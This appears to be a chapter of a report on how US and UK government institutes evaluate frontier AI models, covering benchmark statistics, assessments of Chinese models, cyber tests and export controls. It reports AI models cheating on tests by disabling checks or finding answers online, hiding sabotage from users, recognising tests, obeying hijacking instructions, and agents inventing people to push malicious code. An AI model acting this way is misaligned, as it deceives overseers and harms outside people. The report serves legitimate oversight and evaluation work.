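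A model's score means little unless it can be compared with other results, and a fair comparison between models gives each one the same tools and the same budget of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. CAISI controls both. Its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores for the same model, probably because the instructions, software and budgets differ. Comparing CAISI's score for one model with a company's own score for another is therefore unreliable. Comparisons with people should state who the people were and how long they had, because "human level" could refer to a student with an hour or a professional with a week.

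### Whether 28 out of 40 beats 24

Suppose model A solves 24 of 40 tasks and model B solves 28. Their success rates are 60% and 70%, so B seems to lead by 10 percentage points. But a different 40 tasks of the same kind would have given somewhat different rates. The standard error estimates how much the difference would typically vary:

√(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 40 + 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 40) = 0.106, or 10.6 percentage points

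A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured difference, so it runs from about −11 to +31 points. The test therefore cannot show whether A or B is better, because the results are compatible with anything from A being 11 points better to B being 31 points better.

That calculation treats the two models as if they attempted different tasks. Usually they attempt the same ones, so evaluators can compare them task by task, which removes the chance that one model got harder tasks. Only the tasks that one model solved and the other failed then matter. With these totals, the strongest evidence for B would be that it solved every task A solved and four more. If the models were equally good, each of those four tasks would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Researchers usually want that probability to be one in twenty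 or less before they call a difference real.

With about 173 separate tasks for each model, the confidence interval around a measured gap of exactly 10 points would just exclude zero. But if the true gap is 10 points, the measured gap will be smaller than that about half the time. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 points, the evaluators would need about 350 tasks per model. If both models attempt the same tasks and disagree on a fifth of them, they would need only about 155. If the evaluators ran the original 40 tasks ten times, they would know more precisely how the models do on those 40 but no more about whether the 40 are typical, so this would not be equivalent to running 400 separate tasks.

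Cybench, a public set of hacking challenges that CAISI uses, has 40 tasks. CAISI also analyzed agent tests on its own version of CVE-Bench, which involves exploiting known software flaws. That analysis covered 15 tasks, so each one was worth almost 7 percentage points.

CAISI gets more information from small benchmarks by combining them using item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore succeeds half the time. CAISI estimates abilities and difficulties from the results of dozens of models, then converts them to a scale on which a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten.

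On that scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, plus or minus 28, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini scored 749, plus or minus 46. The gap is 51 points, and the margin of error on that gap is about 54 if the two errors are independent, so CAISI was right to call the models similar. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's stronger model, scored 1,260, which means it would solve about 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

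Using a single ability score means assuming that a task that is hard for one model is hard for all. That is doubtful for a model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking, and CAISI fitted a separate scale for cyber tasks in its GLM-5.2 assessment. The margins of error also cover only random variation, so they would be just as narrow if a model had memorised the answers.

The last step is to write the report, where the most common error is a headline stronger than the figures support. Typically, a report says one model "outperforms" another without giving a confidence interval, the number of attempts or the settings. CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment has a good format. Each part gives CAISI's overall judgement and results, then the developer's own claims, and sometimes a comment on why the two differ.

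### The 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

DeepSeek's R1 model surprised Washington in early 2025. In testimony to a House committee, Tim Fist complained that the government's first reaction relied entirely on DeepSeek's own analysis of what its model could do. CAISI published an independent evaluation on 30 September.

The evaluators compared three DeepSeek models (R1, an update called R1-0528, and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, they used 19 benchmarks, some public and some that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies. They tested capabilities, cost, security and political censorship, and collected data on how widely people used the models. Ticong (2025) notes in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* that they ran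 DeepSeek's models from downloaded weights instead of using the company's online service.

The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, as CAISI listed it for six of the seven models in December 2025.

| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 | 26.7 |
| Cybench (hacking challenges) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 | 16.7 |
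| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 | 25.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 | 82.7 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 | 72.6 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 | 75.0 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 | 58.3 |

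The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on all eight benchmarks. The lead was about one point on general knowledge and more than 30 on Cybench. Cybench has only 40 tasks, but GPT-5's lead on it is far too large to be due to chance. Opus 4's seven-point lead over V3.1 on the same benchmark is probably too small to rule out chance.

CAISI found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance across 13 benchmarks, although DeepSeek advertised low prices. A model with a lower advertised price can cost more to use if it needs more text or more attempts to finish a job.

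The security results were worse for DeepSeek. In an agent-hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in an email or document that an AI agent will read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to obey such instructions. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. R1-0528 also answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when evaluators used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models.

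CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did, though the underlying rates were low. According to Ticong, V3.1 agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2–3% for the American models.

The evaluators also reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January, but NIST listed adoption among the areas where DeepSeek lagged.

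### Later assessments of Chinese models

In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. CAISI found that it was heavily censored in Chinese, where its answers agreed with about 26% of Chinese Communist Party talking points, and much less censored in English, where they agreed with 7%. An evaluator testing only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

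CAISI next reported on DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 1 May 2026. DeepSeek's own benchmarks suggested that the model matched American models released two months earlier, but CAISI found that it performed similarly to GPT-5, which was eight months old. The result on cost reversed the earlier finding, as V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more.

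Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, and CAISI judged in July that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, and about as good at hacking as one from February. On ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack, it scored 21%, compared with 57% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks in the test succeeded against it, a large change from the DeepSeek results of 2025. When CAISI used software that searches for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones.

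The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly evaluated a second Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. On harder tasks, neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2 produced a full exploit, while the leading American models did so in 20 of 41, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

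### Whether the mandate shaped the findings

Eric Hartford (2025), in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the first evaluation "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford has a stake because he develops open models, including some without safeguards, but several of his objections are about method. He argued that CAISI left out American open models such as Meta's Llama, did not test American models for American bias, and used private benchmarks that nobody else could check. He also accused NIST of blurring the difference between using DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and running downloaded weights, which need not send data anywhere.

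CAISI's mandate shaped the questions it studied. The AI Action Plan told CAISI to study Chinese models for agreement with Chinese Communist Party talking points and gave it no similar task for American models. In March 2026, NIST listed tracking competition with China among the center's areas of focus, along with encouraging the adoption of American AI abroad.

It also affected the wording. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) repeated the word "adversary". NIST's summary compared DeepSeek with the best American model on each benchmark, which is a fair way to measure the frontier but flatters the American side. CAISI also tested an American open-weight model,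 gpt-oss, which Hartford overlooked when he listed missing comparisons. DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks in the table. NIST left this out of its key findings, though a reader choosing between open models would have wanted to know it.

There is much less evidence that the mandate distorted the measurements. CAISI later published results that were awkward for the American side, including DeepSeek's cost advantage and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. For the 2026 cost comparison, it chose the American model by a stated rule that only one model met. Britain's institute, which has no duty to promote American companies, reached similar conclusions about how far Chinese models lag. In July 2026 it found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The two institutes work together, so this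 is not fully independent confirmation, but their agreement would be hard to explain if CAISI had invented the lag.

Private benchmarks do keep outsiders from checking the results, but CAISI could let a second institute rerun them.

CAISI's tests can show that a model obeys hidden instructions more often than rival models do, but not that its developer intended this. They also cannot rule out a back door triggered only by a secret phrase, because evaluators are unlikely to type the phrase by accident. Hartford was right that the evaluation contained no evidence of a back door. He suggested that doubters run the weights and watch for network traffic. This would show whether the software contacts anyone by itself, but not what an agent does once its user has given it an email account.

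The security comparisons also mix models with products. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI tested American models with the filters their developers provide to the public and Chinese models without any, as someone running them at home would. The results are useful to a buyer choosing between those two arrangements, but they are weaker evidence about which country's developers train safer models.

### Britain's test of Claude Mythos Preview

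UK AISI had a different purpose when it evaluated an American model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026. The institute wanted to know whether the model could carry out cyberattacks that would matter to British organisations, and it ended its account with advice on defending against them.

The first part used capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden text. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level challenges. Mythos Preview completed them 73% of the time, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

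Those challenges test skills separately, but a real attacker has to combine many of them. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to take over completely. The evaluators estimate that a human would need 20 hours. They gave each model network access and up to 100 million tokens per attempt. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in three of ten attempts and completing an average of 22 steps. Opus 4.6 had the next-highest average, at 16 steps. Mythos Preview failed to complete a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment. It got stuck in the office systems, so the evaluators learned little about its skill with industrial ones.

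The UK AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. The earlier version had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. With only ten attempts each, the interval for the difference runs from about −12 to +72 percentage points, so that result alone does not show that the newer version was better. The success on Cooling Tower is more informative because no model had completed it before.

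Ten attempts are too few to rank models reliably, but they can show that an attack is possible. Three successes are enough for that, even though the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If all ten attempts fail, the attack could still be possible, because a model that succeeds in 26% of attempts would fail all ten about one time in twenty.

The institute stated the test's main limitation, which was that the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows a danger to small, poorly protected companies whose networks an attacker has already entered, but it does not show that Mythos Preview could defeat a well-defended bank. The institute planned simulations with active defences, partly because its older tests were becoming too easy. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reported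 that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had scored close to 100% on some of those tests.

### Why agents are harder to test

An evaluator can compare a model's answer to a question with a key. An agent might take hundreds of steps, use several tools and change the computer it is working on. Its score depends partly on the software that connects the model to those tools. A run can also take hours, so evaluators can do fewer of them. The automatic grader usually checks only the final state, which an agent can sometimes reach in a way nobody intended.

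In late 2025 CAISI searched its old transcripts for this kind of cheating, using a language model to read them and people to confirm what it found. GPT-5 had found answers to Cybench challenges online three times. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five of 498 software tasks without properly fixing the problem, in one case by switching off the failing check. On CVE-Bench, GPT-4o was supposed to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw, but it flooded the server with data until it stopped responding. Successful cheating was fairly rare on most of the benchmarks, and five tasks in 498 hardly change a score, but a few loopholes could change the ranking on a 15-task benchmark.

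The UK AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that every model it had tested for cheating tried to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* put GPT-5.4's rate at 14.1%. The models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often did not mention it in their chain of thought. Evaluators therefore need to check what an agent did as well as the reasoning it wrote down.

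An agent may also work out who is testing it. In April 2026 UK AISI placed an agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and tried to hide the institute's identity. The agent still identified the institute by name and inferred who was operating it. A model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or do worse on purpose.

Cutting off the internet prevents some cheating, but UK AISI used to allow access in cyber tests because real attackers have it and an agent may need to download tools. On 28 July 2026, its security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of these tests. The evaluators had run a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 actions that agents took against real people and organisations outside the test, across 10 of those runs. Anthropic's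 Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

Part of the cause was an ordinary error in test design, which in some runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in runs without the error, and nobody had told them to deceive anyone. The institute could not say how often this would happen elsewhere, or whether the agent understood that the people were real. It now requires a reason for internet access in each test, monitors agents while they run, and checks that every challenge has a legitimate solution. Other institutes could add this last check with an afternoon's work.

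### Tests of safeguards

Capability tests and safeguard tests need different versions of a model. In its GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI switched off the American models' outer filters to measure capability and left them on to test safeguards. It did not remove the models' trained tendency to refuse requests, so its capability scores could still be slightly low.

Evaluators usually begin by making harmful requests directly and counting refusals. They then repeat the requests using known techniques for bypassing safeguards. They should also measure whether the answers are useful, because a model can respond without refusing and still produce nonsense. CAISI found that publicly known bypass techniques often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

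Obviously criminal requests are easier for a model to refuse than ambiguous ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious cyber requests CAISI wrote, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working attack with no stated malicious purpose. Security professionals do similar work legitimately, so refusing those tasks would not always be correct. A good test would also count how often a model refuses harmless requests, because otherwise a developer could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

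Readers can easily infer too much from safeguard test scores. A model that resists the attack techniques published so far may still fail against someone who spends a month looking for a new one. For open-weight models, the score is only a lower limit on how easily people can misuse them, because anyone who runs the weights can remove the safeguards.

### Blind data and confidential tests

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory opened a different kind of testing service in July 2026, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation. A laboratory can give NIST an unpublished dataset and a task, and NIST measures how well leading models perform the task. A developer can submit a model and learn how it compares with others on the same data and scoring. According to NIST (2026), the data stay inside a closed environment, so nobody can use them to train a model.

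NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* deals well with memorised answers and gives scientists a test of their own kind of work. So far it adds little to the study of dangerous capabilities. The first three tasks involve analysing images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and developers choose whether to take part. AITE scheduled its first evaluations for August 2026.

A hospital may be unable to release patient records even to NIST, and an employer may not want to share records of how its staff use AI. CAISI's research agreement with OpenMined, signed in March 2026, partly addresses such cases. OpenMined's software, PySyft, lets researchers analyse data without seeing or copying them (ExecutiveGov, *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations*, 2026). Typically, the researcher writes the analysis, and the owner approves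 it, runs it on the real data and releases only the result. CAISI's *Announcement* (2026) gives the effect of AI on workers' productivity as an example of what evaluators might measure.

Confidential testing is harder with agents. CAISI had to read transcripts to discover that GPT-5 was looking up answers and that o4-mini had switched off a failing check, because scores alone would not have shown either. But a transcript can contain the material that the owner wants to keep private, so an institute that tests agents confidentially will need permission to inspect at least some of the runs.

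## What happens after a test: fixes, delays and blocked releases

A developer that learns of a fault from a government test may carry on as planned, fix the fault, or delay the launch. A government can also stop a release, as the US Commerce Department did with two of Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Findings that change nothing visible

Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026, UK AISI tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research while working as a research agent. The testers found no sabotage when the model started a task from scratch. When they placed it in a task where sabotage was already under way, it actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs and hid this from the user in 76% of those runs. In separate hacking tests, the model tried to cheat in 12% of samples. The summary of these results in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) mentions no change to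 the model in response.

That may have been reasonable, since the rates were no worse than those of the previous model, GPT-5.5. UK AISI also found that monitoring software was much less reliable when it saw only the model's actions than when it could read the model's reasoning. Because the results were published, companies that use GPT-5.6 as an agent know to keep its reasoning and check it.

In June 2026 officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while it continued testing, according to unnamed people cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Without published assessments, outsiders may learn of a fault in an American model only if the developer mentions it.

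### Repairs after government tests

The fastest documented repair dates from July 2025, when OpenAI fixed two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). ChatGPT Agent operates a computer for its user. CAISI's testers had early access to it and found the flaws when they later attacked the released version. The flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the agent's computer and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. They seemed useless at first because of other protections, but the testers got past those by adding an agent-hijacking attack. The combination worked about half the time.

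UK AISI's work with OpenAI took longer and covered more. From May 2025, its testers attacked the protections against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, looking for universal jailbreaks, which get past the safeguards for a whole class of harmful requests. After each round, OpenAI strengthened the protections and the testers tried again, with meetings about once a week. The testers produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Depending on the report, OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its policies, or retrained its classifiers, the smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers. By the end, UK AISI judged that developing a universal attack would require sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms.

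Anthropic gave both institutes early versions of its classifiers. Government testers found they could get harmful content through by adding a false note that a human had reviewed it. They also disguised requests with ciphers and split harmful text into pieces that looked innocent. Anthropic patched the false-note weakness and improved its detection of disguised text. In response to one universal jailbreak, the company restructured its safeguards instead of patching a single flaw, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Anthropic did not say how long the fixes took or which institute made which findings.

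These accounts all come from the companies that made the repairs. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) credited the improvements to CAISI's research but referred readers to the companies' posts for details, and UK AISI did the same. The institutes are unlikely to have endorsed a false account. But although OpenAI reported making the fix in "one business day", it did not report that CAISI had retested ChatGPT Agent, so readers cannot tell whether the fix held.

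A repair may also stop only the attack that prompted it. UK AISI found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. According to the security vendor Penligent, the institute found more universal jailbreaks in every round of testing before the GPT-5.6 launch, and it expected others to be found after OpenAI dealt with those.

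### What system cards credit to each institute

A system card is often the only public record of a government test. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on the cyber evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that two later cards, OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models, each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI.

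UK AISI has far more money and staff, which probably explains part of the difference. Secrecy may explain some of it too, because a developer cannot publish a classified finding. Developers also decide what their cards include and have no duty to mention every tester. The credits are therefore weak evidence of how skilled each institute is, and CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was as inventive as anything the companies attribute to the British testers. The credits are better evidence of how much a customer can learn from each institute's work, and in mid-2026 customers could learn much more from UK AISI's.

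### The delay of GPT-5.6

In June 2026 the US government restricted models from two competitors, Anthropic and OpenAI. The dates of the restrictions overlap, and the action against Anthropic probably affected how OpenAI responded.

| Date in 2026 | Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable to the public and Mythos to selected partners | |
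| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic takes both models offline | |
| 24 June | | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discusses the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman |
| 26 June | Mythos returns for listed US organisations | OpenAI announces a limited release to a small group of partners |
| 30 June | The department lifts all the controls | |
| 1 July | Fable returns | |
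| 7 July | | OpenAI announces the date of the public launch |
| 9 July | | OpenAI releases the model to everyone |

Two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science policy, wanted OpenAI's next model to go first to partners the government had approved, and they asked the company to arrange this. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing an unnamed source, described this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had already shown the White House what the model could do. According to another unnamed source, Lutnick still wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

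The officials cited no legal power, because this was a request. Gold (2026) reported in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI agreed but objected to such a process becoming "the long-term default". The government had just forced OpenAI's main rival to withdraw two products, so refusing would have been a considerable risk.

CAISI then ran more tests while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light, but a White House official disputed this, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official was right about the law, since the June executive order rules out mandatory clearance. But a company that delays its launch until officials finish testing is in much the same position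 as one that needs their permission.

The tests may have led to improvements. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" after discussions with the administration and called the government's technical abilities "impressive", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). If those changes fixed serious flaws, the delay of about two weeks was worth it. But neither side has published a list of the changes, what CAISI found, or what result would have blocked the model's release.

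The reason for the delay is also open to doubt. Axios' source said GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, but OpenAI's testers could not get it to carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target without human help. In *GPT-5.6*, the commentator thezvi judged from the early system card that the model was well short of Mythos. The request also held back two smaller versions, which thezvi thought OpenAI could safely release immediately.

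### The block on Fable and Mythos

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic built Fable for general use, with strong safeguards, and Mythos for organisations that defend computer systems, with fewer safeguards. Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI and others together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters report published in Dawn, 2026).

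Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way past some of the safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a White House call about something else on 11 June, and officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) attributes this account, and most details of the next 24 hours, to unnamed sources. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026).

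The next morning Bessent discussed the problem with the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and others. Officials checked Amazon's findings with the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof", a White House official told Politico (Cai and Haslett 2026, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*). They asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily and, by the company's account, gave it 90 minutes. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the bypass was narrow. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter signed by Lutnick that gave no specific details of the concern.

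Lutnick relied on two powers. One, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department privately tell a company that it needs a licence if a product might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China or Russia. Anthropic now needed a licence before any foreign national could use the models, even inside the United States, including its own employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

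This was a new and legally doubtful use of export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the department did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export. A bill in Congress would give the department the power to control remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

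### Whether CAISI's results mattered

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the block "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When a member asked whether his bureau had done the analysis itself, he said that another part of the department handled assessments and named CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). He also confirmed that there had been no interagency review. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but that its evaluations had little influence on the decision.

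The public evidence favours Transformer's account. The technical check that officials described to Politico came from the National Security Agency, and Kessler did not claim that CAISI had recommended a block. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) also says that CAISI tested both the original safeguards and their replacements and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". It would be odd for CAISI to agree to that if its own findings had justified the shutdown. However, CAISI has not published its own account, and Anthropic had an incentive to quote the most flattering part of CAISI's assessment.

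The government may also have had concerns that no jailbreak test could settle. Anthropic had given more organisations access to Mythos, and officials suspected that one organisation with access, a South Korean telecommunications company, had ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also connected the decision to China. If officials were mainly worried about who could reach the model, testing its safeguards would have addressed only part of their concern.

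CAISI's role is easier to see in the models' return. Anthropic trained a new classifier to block Amazon's technique, and CAISI tested it. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. On 26 June Lutnick let listed organisations use Mythos again but kept the right to change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later he lifted the remaining controls. He based this decision on an updated evaluation of the risk of diversion and on Anthropic's promises to report malicious activity and work with the government on future releases (Baran, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). The department can restore the controls if Anthropic breaks those promises or circumstances change (iTnews, *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable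 and Mythos AI models*).

Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". A week later, discussing OpenAI's case, the White House official denied that the government grants approvals.

### Why the threshold matters

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the block "would have never happened" if Anthropic had taken Amazon's finding seriously and moved to fix the problem or pause access. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an official with a similar view. On this account, the jailbreak could have led to a quiet repair or a worldwide shutdown, depending on the impression Amodei made during a few phone calls.

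Forkast argued that UK AISI's findings about GPT-5.6 were potentially more serious than the reported flaw in Anthropic's Fable, yet OpenAI was able to release its model. The different treatment may have been justified, since OpenAI had dealt with the reported attacks before the launch. But officials had not announced beforehand that this was the standard, so Anthropic could not have known to meet it.

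If nobody has agreed in advance which test results call for action, someone has to decide what a result means once it arrives. Senior officials then tend to listen to people they already talk to. Jassy could reach the Treasury secretary within a day, while a small security company with the same evidence might have waited weeks for a reply. The testers may be the easiest people to overrule, even though they may know the most about the model.

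On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick which evaluations and evidence thresholds he had used, whether the department had judged other models by the same standard, and who would decide on Fable's return (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The department could have answered these questions briefly if it had already had a written rule.

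One possible rule is that the government should act only when a jailbreak lets an ordinary user do something that no widely available model can do. Under that rule, Anthropic's most important evidence would have been its report that every model it tried for comparison, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, also thought the government's reaction was out of proportion. CAISI could have repeated the comparison while the models stayed online with extra monitoring.

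Anthropic has since begun working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's description, Amazon's technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. That would score low for added capability but probably high for ease of use, so the companies will also need a rule for combining the scores. A government should be careful about adopting a rule written entirely by the companies it would apply to.

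### The case for discretion

Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. OpenAI replaced several of its older tests for the GPT-5.6 card because they no longer distinguished well between new models. A result can also depend on a detail that the threshold's drafters never considered. The evaluator METR estimated the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 completes half the time, measured by how long they take a person. According to thezvi, the estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. A 100-hour limit would have blocked the model under the second scoring rule but not the first.

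Officials also receive intelligence that testers do not, and the next dangerous ability may be one that nobody has listed. A rule that forbade them to act in such cases would be reckless. Kessler went further, telling the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary process. That threat seems to work, but it gives developers a reason to keep officials happy, which may have little to do with making a model safer.

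The objections are good reasons to revise a threshold often and allow exceptions, but they do not justify having no threshold. The classified threshold in the June executive order only determines which models the government reviews, so there is still no threshold for which results should stop a release. A better rule would expire after six months unless officials renewed it. It would name the person who may depart from it and require that person to give the developer written reasons for doing so. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department could publish the technical limits in a holding category of its existing export-control list. Every developer would then see the same limits.

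### How to tell whether anyone used a result

A test result affects a decision only if the opposite result would have led to a different one. If Fable would have gone offline even after a perfect score from CAISI, then CAISI's score had no effect on the decision, even if the test was scientifically sound.

Outsiders can seldom tell directly whether a test led to a fix, delay or block, but they can look for a written finding that predates the decision, a specific change that followed, and a retest by the people who found the fault. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards has all three. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent lacks only a reported retest. Fable's return involved a specific repair that CAISI tested, although Amazon had found the fault. Testing of GPT-5.6 was followed by "many changes", a phrase too vague to show what was changed. No public document connects the block itself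 to a finding by CAISI.

An institute can keep this evidence without publishing anything sensitive. For each serious finding, it could record the date, who received it, what the developer or agency did, and whether the fault was still there on a retest. It could then publish yearly totals. If an institute reported 20 serious findings, 15 repairs and 6 successful retests, a legislator could ask about the five unrepaired faults and the nine repairs without a successful retest.

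## Keeping leadership, money and the right to publish: the US center under pressure

In the summer of 2026, while the Commerce Department was blocking and then readmitting Anthropic's models, the department's testing center lost its director and most of its ability to speak publicly. A testing institute needs someone in charge, enough money and staff to test the next model, a clear chain of command, and permission to share its findings with outsiders. By November the US center was short of all four, though its scientists had kept testing models.

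### Directors who did not stay

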